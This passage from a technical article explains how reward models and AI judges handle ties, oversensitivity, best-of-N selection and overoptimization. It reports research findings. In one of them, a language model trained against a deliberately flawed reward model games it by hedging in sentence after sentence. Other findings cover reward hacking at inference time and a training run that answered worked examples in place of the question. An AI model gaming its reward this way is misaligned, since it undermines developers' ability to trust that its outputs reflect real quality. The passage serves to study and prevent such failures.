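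| Tie-aware agreement | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery when picking from two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, the judge had given equal ratings but the reference labels favoured one answer. When it compared the two answers directly, the judge almost always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were right. Accuracy rose from 66% when the answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart. The judge could therefore detect differences between many of the answers it had rated equally.

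Both recoveries in the table are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. They also match the formula 2w − 1 for two answers when every pair has equal weight. The judge was more accurate on pairs that differed greatly in quality, so weighting pairs by that difference would probably raise the second figure.

Results for choosing from four answers are mixed. In an exploratory test, Landesberg picked the answer that won the most comparisons. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, and the share of prompts on which the judge picked the best answer rose from 31.8% to 40.8%. But hardly any prompts had all six comparisons that four answers require, so this is not a fair test of the full method.

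A smaller test did use all six comparisons, and direct comparison did worse than separate ratings.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from four ratings | Recovery from six comparisons | Recovery from four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more text than the ratings, 2.4 times as much with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as much with GPT-5, because the judge has to read every answer three times. The test had so few prompts, and no confidence intervals, that it can't establish that ratings are generally better. But it does mean a gain on pairs may not carry over to larger groups.

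A judge's comparisons can contradict each other. It may say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found contradictions in 15.2% of the groups of answers they had Llama 3.1 70B judge. Most involved ties, such as when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie.

Some of those ties came from how researchers combine verdicts. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often ask twice, swapping the order, and record a tie if the verdict changes. This ignores how strongly the judge favoured each answer. *TrustJudge* instead uses the judge's internal probabilities to settle such cases, which cut the share of contradictory groups to 4.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner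 raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

Direct comparison also seems to work better for stronger judges than for weaker ones. In the best set-ups that Wang, Zhang and Choi tried on RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 90.5% when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it rated them separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2% when choosing and 79.3% when rating.

Showing the judge all the answers at once takes only one call. When GPT-4o ranked six answers together on MT-Bench, a set of conversations labelled by people, it put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 83.2% when it rated answers separately. But ranking answers together was the format most sensitive to the order in which they appeared.

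### Averaging over the scores a judge might give

Developers can also break ties without any comparisons, by averaging the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. A language model judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and gives answer B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. Both receive an 8 under the usual method, but their average scores are 7.6 and 8.4.

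Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods across four judges and several formats and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The results below are for pairs from RewardBench, with each answer rated separately on a nine-point scale.

| Judge | Accuracy with the most likely score | Accuracy with the average score | Tie rate with the most likely score | Accuracy of the average on those ties |
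|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

These accuracies count a tie as half right. GPT-4o ties on 17% of comparisons, so breaking those ties with 72% accuracy instead of 50% should add about 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the four-point gain. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for most of Llama's gain.

A finer scale didn't reliably reduce ties on its own. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a score from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%, while Llama's fell from 35% to 24%. When they rounded the average score to the nearest whole number on the same scale, ties fell to 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama. The extra levels helped mainly when averaging spread the scores across them. *TrustJudge* combines a finer scale with averaging, which cut conflicts between Llama 3.1 70B's ratings and its direct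 comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs.

Asking a judge to reason before it gives a score can reduce this benefit. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, writing an explanation first concentrated GPT-4o's probabilities on fewer scores, cutting their spread by more than half. Accuracy with the average score fell only slightly for GPT-4o but dropped from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used 2024 models and short explanations, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

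These studies measured agreement and consistency, not the quality of selected answers. This kind of averaging also requires the judge's probabilities, which not every provider offers. Without them, a developer can average several ratings of each answer instead. When Landesberg averaged five ratings per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This took 20 calls per prompt instead of four. In a simulation that re-rated only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, accuracy was 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.

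## Score differences between equally good answers

Judges with coarse scales give equal scores to answers that differ in quality. Reward models that output a continuous number have the opposite problem. They almost never give two answers the same score, so they rank one above the other even when neither is better. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. Most benchmarks can't detect it because they only test whether a reward model prefers a better answer to a worse one.

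### Six correct answers to one question

Viswanathan and colleagues use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tennis tournament has several events, so many names are correct. The table lists ArmoRM's scores for eight answers.

| Answer | Won in 2019 | ArmoRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 |
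| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | Nothing | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | Nothing | 0.031 |

The scores seem to depend on fame as well as correctness. Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners but got different scores. Both men's doubles champions scored below Sock.

Skywork's 2024 reward model scored the answer "Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Farah" at −19.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 18-point gap predicts that people would choose Farah over Djokovic about once in 65 million comparisons. A slight preference for Djokovic would be defensible because some users may expect a singles champion, but nothing justifies a gap this large.

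### Discriminative ability and specificity

To measure the two faults separately, Viswanathan and colleagues treat any score gap of ε or less as a tie, where ε is a chosen tolerance. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, they define

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

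The eight Wimbledon answers make 28 pairs. Twelve pairs contain a correct and a wrong answer, and 16 contain two equally good answers (15 with both correct, one with both wrong). With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM ranks the correct answer higher in seven of the 12 unequal pairs, for a discriminative ability of 58%. It ties three of the 16 equal pairs, for a specificity of 19%. A larger tolerance would raise specificity and lower discriminative ability.

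If a benchmark counts ties between equal answers as correct, as Razin and colleagues do in their definition, then with a tolerance of zero

agreement score = (share of unequal pairs) × (discriminative ability) + (share of equal pairs) × (specificity)

Ordinary benchmarks contain no equal pairs, so the second term disappears. Suppose a reward model scored all six champions above both wrong answers but gave each of the eight answers a different score. Its agreement score would be 100% on the unequal pairs but only 43% (12 out of 28) on all pairs. Adding more wrong answers to each prompt doesn't fix this. A prompt with one right answer and three wrong ones contains three pairs of wrong answers, but the benchmark doesn't measure the score differences within those pairs.

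### The limit of 5/6

Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be badly oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level adds one point to the score, and each score includes independent noise drawn uniformly from between −½ and ½. The noise can never close a one-point gap, so the better answer always scores higher. But two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score, so specificity is zero without a tolerance.

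We choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. We then add ½ to the noise in each of the two scores and call the results x and y, so each pair of answers corresponds to a random point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1.

- If the answers are equally good, their scores differ by more than ε when |x − y| > ε. Those points fill two corner triangles with legs of 1 − ε and a combined area of (1 − ε)². Specificity is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)², which equals ε(2 − ε).
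- If the answers are one level apart, the better one leads by 1 + x − y. The lead is ε or less in one corner triangle with legs of ε and an area of ε²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore 1 − ε²/2.

At tolerance ε, the average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its slope, 1 − (3/2)ε, is zero at ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6.

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
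|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

If there are only two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between them sorts every answer correctly and scores 100% on both measures. The threshold uses the same scores, so those scores contain enough information to sort the answers. The limit of 5/6 comes from comparing answers in pairs with a fixed tolerance.

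It also depends on the noise being as wide as possible without reversing a pair. If the noise ranged only from −¼ to ¼, a tolerance of ½ would score 100% on both measures. Viswanathan and colleagues show that a halfway cut still has the higher average when the noise is normally distributed, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the reward model approaches perfection. In practice, nobody knows in advance where to put the cut.

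### The Ties domain of RewardBench 2

One domain of RewardBench 2 does test how reward models treat equal answers. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand, with some help from language models. A typical one is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score has two parts:

- **Accuracy (60%)** is the share of prompts on which every right answer scores above every wrong one.
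- **Margin (40%)** is the share of prompts on which the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

Suppose a reward model gives the correct colours scores from 5 to 8 and the best wrong answer a 1. It gets full credit because the gap of 4 between the lowest correct score and the best wrong one exceeds the spread of 3 among the correct answers. But a three-point difference corresponds to a prediction that 95% of people would prefer the highest-scoring correct colour to the lowest-scoring one. A model can therefore be quite oversensitive to differences between correct answers and still get full credit in this domain.

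The margin test also has little effect on the overall score, because it counts for only a fifteenth of the total. The whole Ties domain counts for a sixth. (Viswanathan and colleagues give the domain's share as a sixteenth, which appears to be a mistake.) A reward model that failed the margin test on every prompt could still score 93% overall.

Many reward models fail it. Skywork's 2024 model scored 99.0% for accuracy but 52.0% for margin, and ArmoRM scored 68.6% and 20.6%. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on Ties depended heavily on the language model it was built on. With the same preference data, which combined two collections, the best reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1%, and the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6%. The Qwen model scored no more than 62.4% when trained on either collection alone. Combining the collections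 helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct much less, raising its score from 71.1% to 76.4%.

### When oversensitivity affects selection

Oversensitivity often does no harm in best-of-N selection. If several answers are equally good and better than the rest, picking any of them gives 100% recovery. Despite its specificity of 19%, ArmoRM would correctly pick Djokovic from the eight Wimbledon answers. Scores on Ties were also less closely related to best-of-N results than scores on most other domains of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their tasks, none of which directly tested how reward models handle equally good answers.

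A reward model's preference between equally good answers changes which ones users see. Suppose that 20% of a language model's answers to a political question argue for one side, and that the reward model always scores them slightly higher than the other answers, which are just as good. Best-of-N selection returns that side whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N. Users then see that side 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with 16. The preference has this effect without changing the agreement score or recovery.

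The same arithmetic applies to a writing style or a type of gift suggestion. If the reward model's preferences varied randomly from prompt to prompt, the selected answers would have no overall slant, but a user who repeated a prompt would still see less variety.

Real reward models have systematic preferences. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This could bias selection when the candidates come from several language models, but it matters less when one language model writes them all.

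A reward model's agreement score reveals little about which kinds of answers the model favors. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (2023) found that reward models that performed similarly on data similar to their training data could score a trained language model's answers very differently.

Training gives a language model many chances to exploit such a preference. To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. In most of their preference pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the two answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

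When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, a language model trained with the resulting reward model at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. When given a riddle about a place that is hard to leave, it initially guessed a casino, but later repeated "possibly due to" in sentence after sentence. With 10% hedging pairs, performance still declined, but less.

### Grouping similar scores

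Viswanathan and colleagues propose giving similar answers the same score, without retraining the reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. Score each answer four times, each time randomly switching off 2% of the units in the network (a technique called dropout), and calculate the standard deviation σ of the four scores.
2. For each pair of answers, estimate the probability that their scores are within a distance Δ of each other.
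3. Form groups in which every pair has a probability above a cutoff p*.
4. Replace each answer's score with the rank of its group.

If each score is normally distributed, the probability in step 2 is

P(|rᵢ − rⱼ| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where d = rᵢ − rⱼ and s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Skywork's models, the researchers set Δ to 10 points and p* to 0.8. If two scores are 6 points apart and s is 3, the probability is 91% and the answers can share a group. If s is 6, it falls to 74% and they can't.

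The formula never gives two scores more than Δ apart a probability above 50%, and for closer scores the probability falls as the uncertainty s rises. With a cutoff above 50%, dropout can therefore prevent a grouping but never cause one, and Δ mostly determines which answers are grouped. This may be why changing the number of dropout samples between three and 12 made almost no difference.

The researchers chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, then tested the method on the Ties domain. They treated scores as tied if the difference between them was at most 10% of the spread of scores on that prompt. Each cell gives the result before and after grouping.

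| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Official Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024) | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2 (2025) | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

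Grouping answers raised every reward model's average of discriminative ability and specificity but lowered its official score. Under the official accuracy test, a reward model fails a prompt if even one right answer shares a group with a wrong one. Grouping lowered the 2024 Skywork model's accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5%. Many of these failures would not matter in best-of-N selection, which only needs the top group to contain no wrong answers.

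Simpler methods did worse. Splitting each prompt's scores at the median cut the same model's discriminative ability to 67.6%, because right answers rarely make up exactly half of the candidates. Averaging the model's scores over the four dropout runs left specificity almost unchanged, so its score differences between equally good answers are probably stable rather than random variation that averaging would remove.

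### Results in training

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the four reward models, using either the original scores or the grouped ones. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the average. They tried a weak and a strong penalty for drifting from the original language model, ran each set-up three times, and tested the trained models on IFEval and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH.

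Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers found no significant difference in the other 14. Training took about 15% longer.

On MATH, grouping scores helped with GRM but may have hurt with Skywork-V2. Llama scored 47.2% before training. With GRM and the weak penalty, training on the original scores lowered this to 39.5%, while training on grouped scores lowered it only to 45.9%. With Skywork-V2 and the weak penalty, the average was 50.1% with the original scores and 47.8% with grouped ones.

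With Skywork-V2 and the strong penalty, the average was lower with grouping (33.4%) than without it (51.6%), because one of the three runs started answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The paper doesn't count this as a significant loss, since the failed run raised the standard deviation to 28 points. It notes that training on the original scores can lead to the same mistake, so grouping may not be the cause, but three runs are too few to tell. All of these results come from one language model and one training algorithm.

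### When grouping discards real differences

Specificity rests on the assumption that some answers are exactly equal in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people can perceive only a limited number of quality levels. If quality varied continuously, hardly any two answers would be exactly equal, and every group of answers treated as equal would contain some real differences.

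Whether this matters for selection depends on how often the answer with the slightly higher score is better. In the ice example, the reward model scored B, the long and vague answer, above A, the clear one. Grouping them and choosing at random would raise the expected rating from 0.60 to 0.75 and recovery from 0% to 50%. But if the reward model had correctly scored A higher, the same grouping would have cut recovery from 100% to 50%.

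Under the paper's model with normal noise, grouping makes selection worse, because even within a group, a higher score makes an answer more likely to be right. If every answer is either right or wrong, and the standard deviation of the noise is half the gap between the two, the original scores put 92% of right–wrong pairs in the correct order. Splitting the scores into two groups at the best possible point orders 71% correctly, reverses 3% and ties the rest, which gives 84% if ties count as half right. Recovery when picking from two answers falls from 84% to 68%.

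The wrong Δ can do much more damage. For ArmoRM, the researchers set Δ to 0.08, but all eight Wimbledon scores lie within 0.053 of each other. Unless dropout changes the scores a lot, all eight answers would fall into one group, and a random choice would have a one-in-four chance of naming someone who didn't win. The answer with the highest original ArmoRM score was Djokovic.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouping in training but not in best-of-N selection. They acknowledge that grouping could slow learning and limit how good the trained language model becomes. In selection, a developer could avoid the loss of quality by using the original scores to choose within the top group, but this would always return the same answer as selecting without grouping, and so would keep the same bias towards one style or viewpoint.

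## Errors among the highest-scored answers

A reward model lowers the quality of the selected answer when the answers it scores highest are worse than those it scores slightly lower. Preferring one of several equally good answers does no harm. As N grows, best-of-N selection returns the highest-scored answers more often, but the agreement score gives them no extra weight.

### Quality at each score rank

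Define an answer's score rank u as the share of the language model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers with rank u. The average quality of the pick is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

The derivation takes three steps:

1. For a randomly sampled answer, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its rank is below t with probability t.
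2. The pick has the highest rank of the N answers, so its rank is below t only if all N ranks are, which has probability t^N.
3. The derivative of t^N is N t^(N−1). This is the probability density of the pick's rank, and averaging Q with these weights gives V(N).

The formula uses only the answers' ranks, not their scores, and assumes that no two answers have the same score. Gui and colleagues attribute the approach to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues' *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

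Suppose that Q(u) = u for the lower 99% of scores, but every answer in the top 1% has a quality of only 0.3, perhaps because the reward model overrates a confident tone. With N = 64, the selected answer comes from that top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%.

| N | Picks from the top 1% | Average quality of the pick | Average quality without the defect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 94% |
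| 16 | 15% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 79% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.65 | 0.98 | 34% |
| 256 | 92% | 0.35 | 1.00 | −29% |

Quality peaks at N = 12. From N = 126, the picks are worse than random ones, which average 0.49. (The recovery column assumes that each answer's quality is exactly Q(u).)

Only 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%, and the reward model ranks some of those pairs correctly. Its agreement score is 98.6%. The formula for normal noise predicts a recovery of more than 99% at that score, for any N.

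### When another candidate stops helping

Adding a candidate changes the pick only if the new answer outscores the current leader. The new answer moves the pick above a given score percentile u, written as a fraction, if the first N answers all fall below u and the new one lands above it, which has probability u^N(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the benefit of going from 16 candidates to 17 depends mostly on how quality changes around the 94th percentile of scores, and the benefit of going from 64 to 65 on how it changes around the 98th.

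Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V can't switch between rising and falling more often than Q does. If quality never falls as the score rank rises, adding candidates never lowers V. If quality rises and then falls, V has a single peak, so a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't raise V.

Testing a reward model with few candidates per prompt shows little about how well it selects from many. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets an absurdly high score regardless of its quality. Such an answer appears on 1.6% of prompts with 16 candidates and on 63% with 1,000. The reward model picks it whenever it appears, so with 1,000 candidates most picks are effectively random. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of test results with up to N candidates can rule out a decline at larger numbers.

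### How the noise decides the outcome

An answer may get an extremely high score because it is very good or because the reward model made a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Take a prompt on which half of the answers are right (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0), with score = quality + noise. An answer with score s is either right, with noise of s − 1, or wrong, with noise of s. If p is the probability density of the noise, Bayes' rule gives

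odds that the answer is right = p(s − 1) / p(s)

The table gives the resulting probability that the answer is right for four kinds of noise.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Normal, twice as wide for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |

- **Normal noise** makes large errors so rare that a higher score is always better evidence. Quality keeps improving with N, although ever more slowly.
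- **Laplace noise** has a density that falls by the same factor with each extra point. Beyond a score of 1, a higher score adds no information, and quality levels off at 73%.
- **Heavy-tailed noise** (here Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) makes an error of 10 points almost as common as one of 9. An extreme score then reveals almost nothing, so quality eventually returns to the 50% of a random pick. For this exact case, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11.
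- **Noise that is larger for wrong answers** can make selection worse than chance. Most very high scores come from wrong answers, simply because their scores vary more. Yet this reward model still puts the right answer first in 67% of right–wrong pairs.

Gui and colleagues proved general versions of all four results for quality with a fixed maximum. They also simulated selecting the highest-scored answer from up to 512 candidates, with quality spread evenly over a fixed range. The selected answer's quality never declined as the number of candidates grew if the noise in the scores was normal or Laplace. It did decline with t-distributed noise of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer means more extreme errors), at every correlation between score and quality they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95.

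Raising the correlation only delayed and reduced the decline in quality. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. The later fall shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. A better reward model of the same type therefore allows a larger N before quality starts to fall, but does not prevent the fall.

When the simulated noise was larger for bad answers, the scorer with 83% agreement did best at N = 32 and had lost 0.6 standard deviations by N = 512. The scorer with the lowest correlation did best at N = 4 and had lost 1.9 standard deviations by N = 512, which left its picks worse than random ones.

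### The origin of overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard way to measure such declines in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human ratings of thousands of candidates per prompt would cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels preference pairs, and smaller reward models learn from those labels (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2024). The smaller models then guide selection or training, and the gold model grades the results.

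Plotting both scores against the strength of selection produces an overoptimization curve. The small model's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then often falls. The horizontal axis measures how far the output has moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-N selection, that distance is

log N − (N − 1)/N

or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

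Coste and colleagues extended selection much further, to N = 12,500, where the distance is 8.4. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Few developers could do this for every user's request, so a decline that begins only near the end of such a curve has little practical importance. Unlike a human panel, the gold model is also a neural network trained on preferences, and it may share errors with the smaller models trained on its labels.

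### Tests on maths problems

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models against correct final answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 easier ones from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer, first with the question and then without it.

When the reward models received the question, none of the eight combinations of model and problem set showed a statistically significant decline up to N = 256. The largest fall from the peak was 0.7 percentage points. The one clear failure was the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500 when it received only the answers. Gui and colleagues investigated this failure by rescoring the same answers in two more ways.

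| What Tulu-3 saw with each answer | Agreement score | Correctness of the top 1% compared with average | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Nothing | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| The words "Question omitted" | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Another problem's question | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points, not significant |

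The failure disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the lack of a question can't be the whole explanation. In the failing version, the answer was the only message and was in the user's slot. Reward models are meant to score a question followed by a reply, so this change of format may have caused the failure. If so, a bug in the software that passes answers to a reward model could cause the same problem.

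The top-scored answers in the failing version were slightly shorter than the rest, so length didn't explain the failure either. They were also less likely to mark a final answer clearly.

### Failures in code

The broader test of 13 reward models on five tasks used the PPE benchmark's stored answers from four language models. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues compared how often the four highest-scored answers to a prompt were correct with the average for all 32. The top four were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

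| Reward model on MBPP+ | Agreement score | Correctness of the top four compared with average | Best N | Loss at N = 32 compared with the best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
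| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |

Four of these reward models agree with the correct labels less than half the time, and the other two barely exceed half. Measuring agreement on this task would therefore have given a developer ample warning of the defect among the models' highest-scored answers. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For the four models with a best N of 1, any selection made the results worse.

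This explains why the agreement score could predict where a limit on N would help almost as well as the comparison of the top four could. Average precision penalises false alarms more heavily, and guessing would score about 0.07. On this measure, the comparison of the top four scored 0.83 and agreement scored 0.75, a difference that is not statistically significant.

A developer can measure the spread of the top scores without labels, but it did worse than guessing as a predictor. Heavy tails in the scores can't be used to tell whether the extreme answers are good or bad.

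Failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also failed on some language models' programs but not on others'. Testing a reward model on one language model's programs may therefore give little information about how well it grades another's.

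The incorrect programs that scored near the top tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often included explanatory text outside the code, but less often included examples or tests. These are only correlations, and all six reward models scored the same pool of answers.

### Reversing the top or the bottom of the ranking

Training a language model to earn higher scores also shifts its output towards the answers that the reward model ranks highest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the result that closely resembles the one for best-of-N selection. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, and a parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β).

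The theorem measures both quality and score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the original model's answers spread evenly along it. It also assumes that the reward model's score depends only on quality, so its errors amount to rearranging the quality levels. Under these assumptions,

average quality after training = ∫₀¹ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The amount of drift depends only on β, so two reward models with different errors move the language model equally far at the same β. Any difference in output quality comes from Q. The weight e^(u/β) grows with u, so errors among the highest-scored answers matter most. Close to u = 1, these weights nearly match those for best-of-N selection when 1/β = N − 1, so β = 1/63 emphasises the highest-scored answers about as much as N = 64.

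Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of either the best or the worst answers and calculated the results exactly. When they reversed the best answers, quality looked acceptable with little training pressure but collapsed as the pressure increased. When the reward model ranked only the top 10% correctly, quality soon approached the optimum. The same kinds of reversal give the following average qualities in best-of-N selection, where a random pick averages 0.50.

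| Reward model's ranking | Agreement score | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 100% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Top 10% reversed | 99% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 19% | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

When choosing from 64 candidates, the reward model that gets 19% of pairs right picks almost perfectly, while the one that gets 75% right does little better than chance. The agreement score ranks the two models in the wrong order because most pairs don't include an answer from the top 10%.

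The table also shows limits to what the theorem implies. Reversing the top 10% does little harm because all of those answers are among the best. In the earlier example, a defect in only the top 1% did much more harm because it put poor answers there. Ranking the top correctly is enough only when N is large. With four candidates, the sample often contains no answer from the top 10%, and the reward model with the reversed bottom does worse than chance.

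Real errors also rarely fit the theorem's assumption, because a reward model may overrate some mediocre answers and not others of the same quality.

### Rubrics that separate strong answers

If accuracy among the highest-scored answers matters most, reward models need training examples of excellent answers, which an average language model seldom writes. Developers can take them from stronger models, but a reward model trained on such data may learn to recognise the stronger models' style. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from adding 5,000 such answers to an ordinary reward model's training data.

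Some researchers have used rubrics to score answers. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Because the criteria describe content, the source of the example answers should matter less. But two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria and tie.

To break these ties, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric and then refine it:

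1. Score a pool of answers from strong language models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scored answers.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and add or revise criteria accordingly.
4. Repeat with the new rubric.

For one medical prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, two good answers tied at first. The refined rubric required the answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging, and only one did.

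Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics at different stages of refinement. The table lists how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" answers came from a weaker Gemini model, the "great" answers from a stronger one, and the diverse set from several strong models.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
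|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But scores also rose on two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline.

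Refinement raised agreement with GPT-4.1 mainly on strong answers. Using four great pairs raised agreement from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of strong answers, counting ties as wrong, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% on weaker pairs. That supports the theory, although the diverse rubrics gave the best training results with slightly lower agreement on strong answers, at 47.9%. The experiments didn't test whether refined rubrics pick better answers in best-of-N selection.

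### Remedies and what they need

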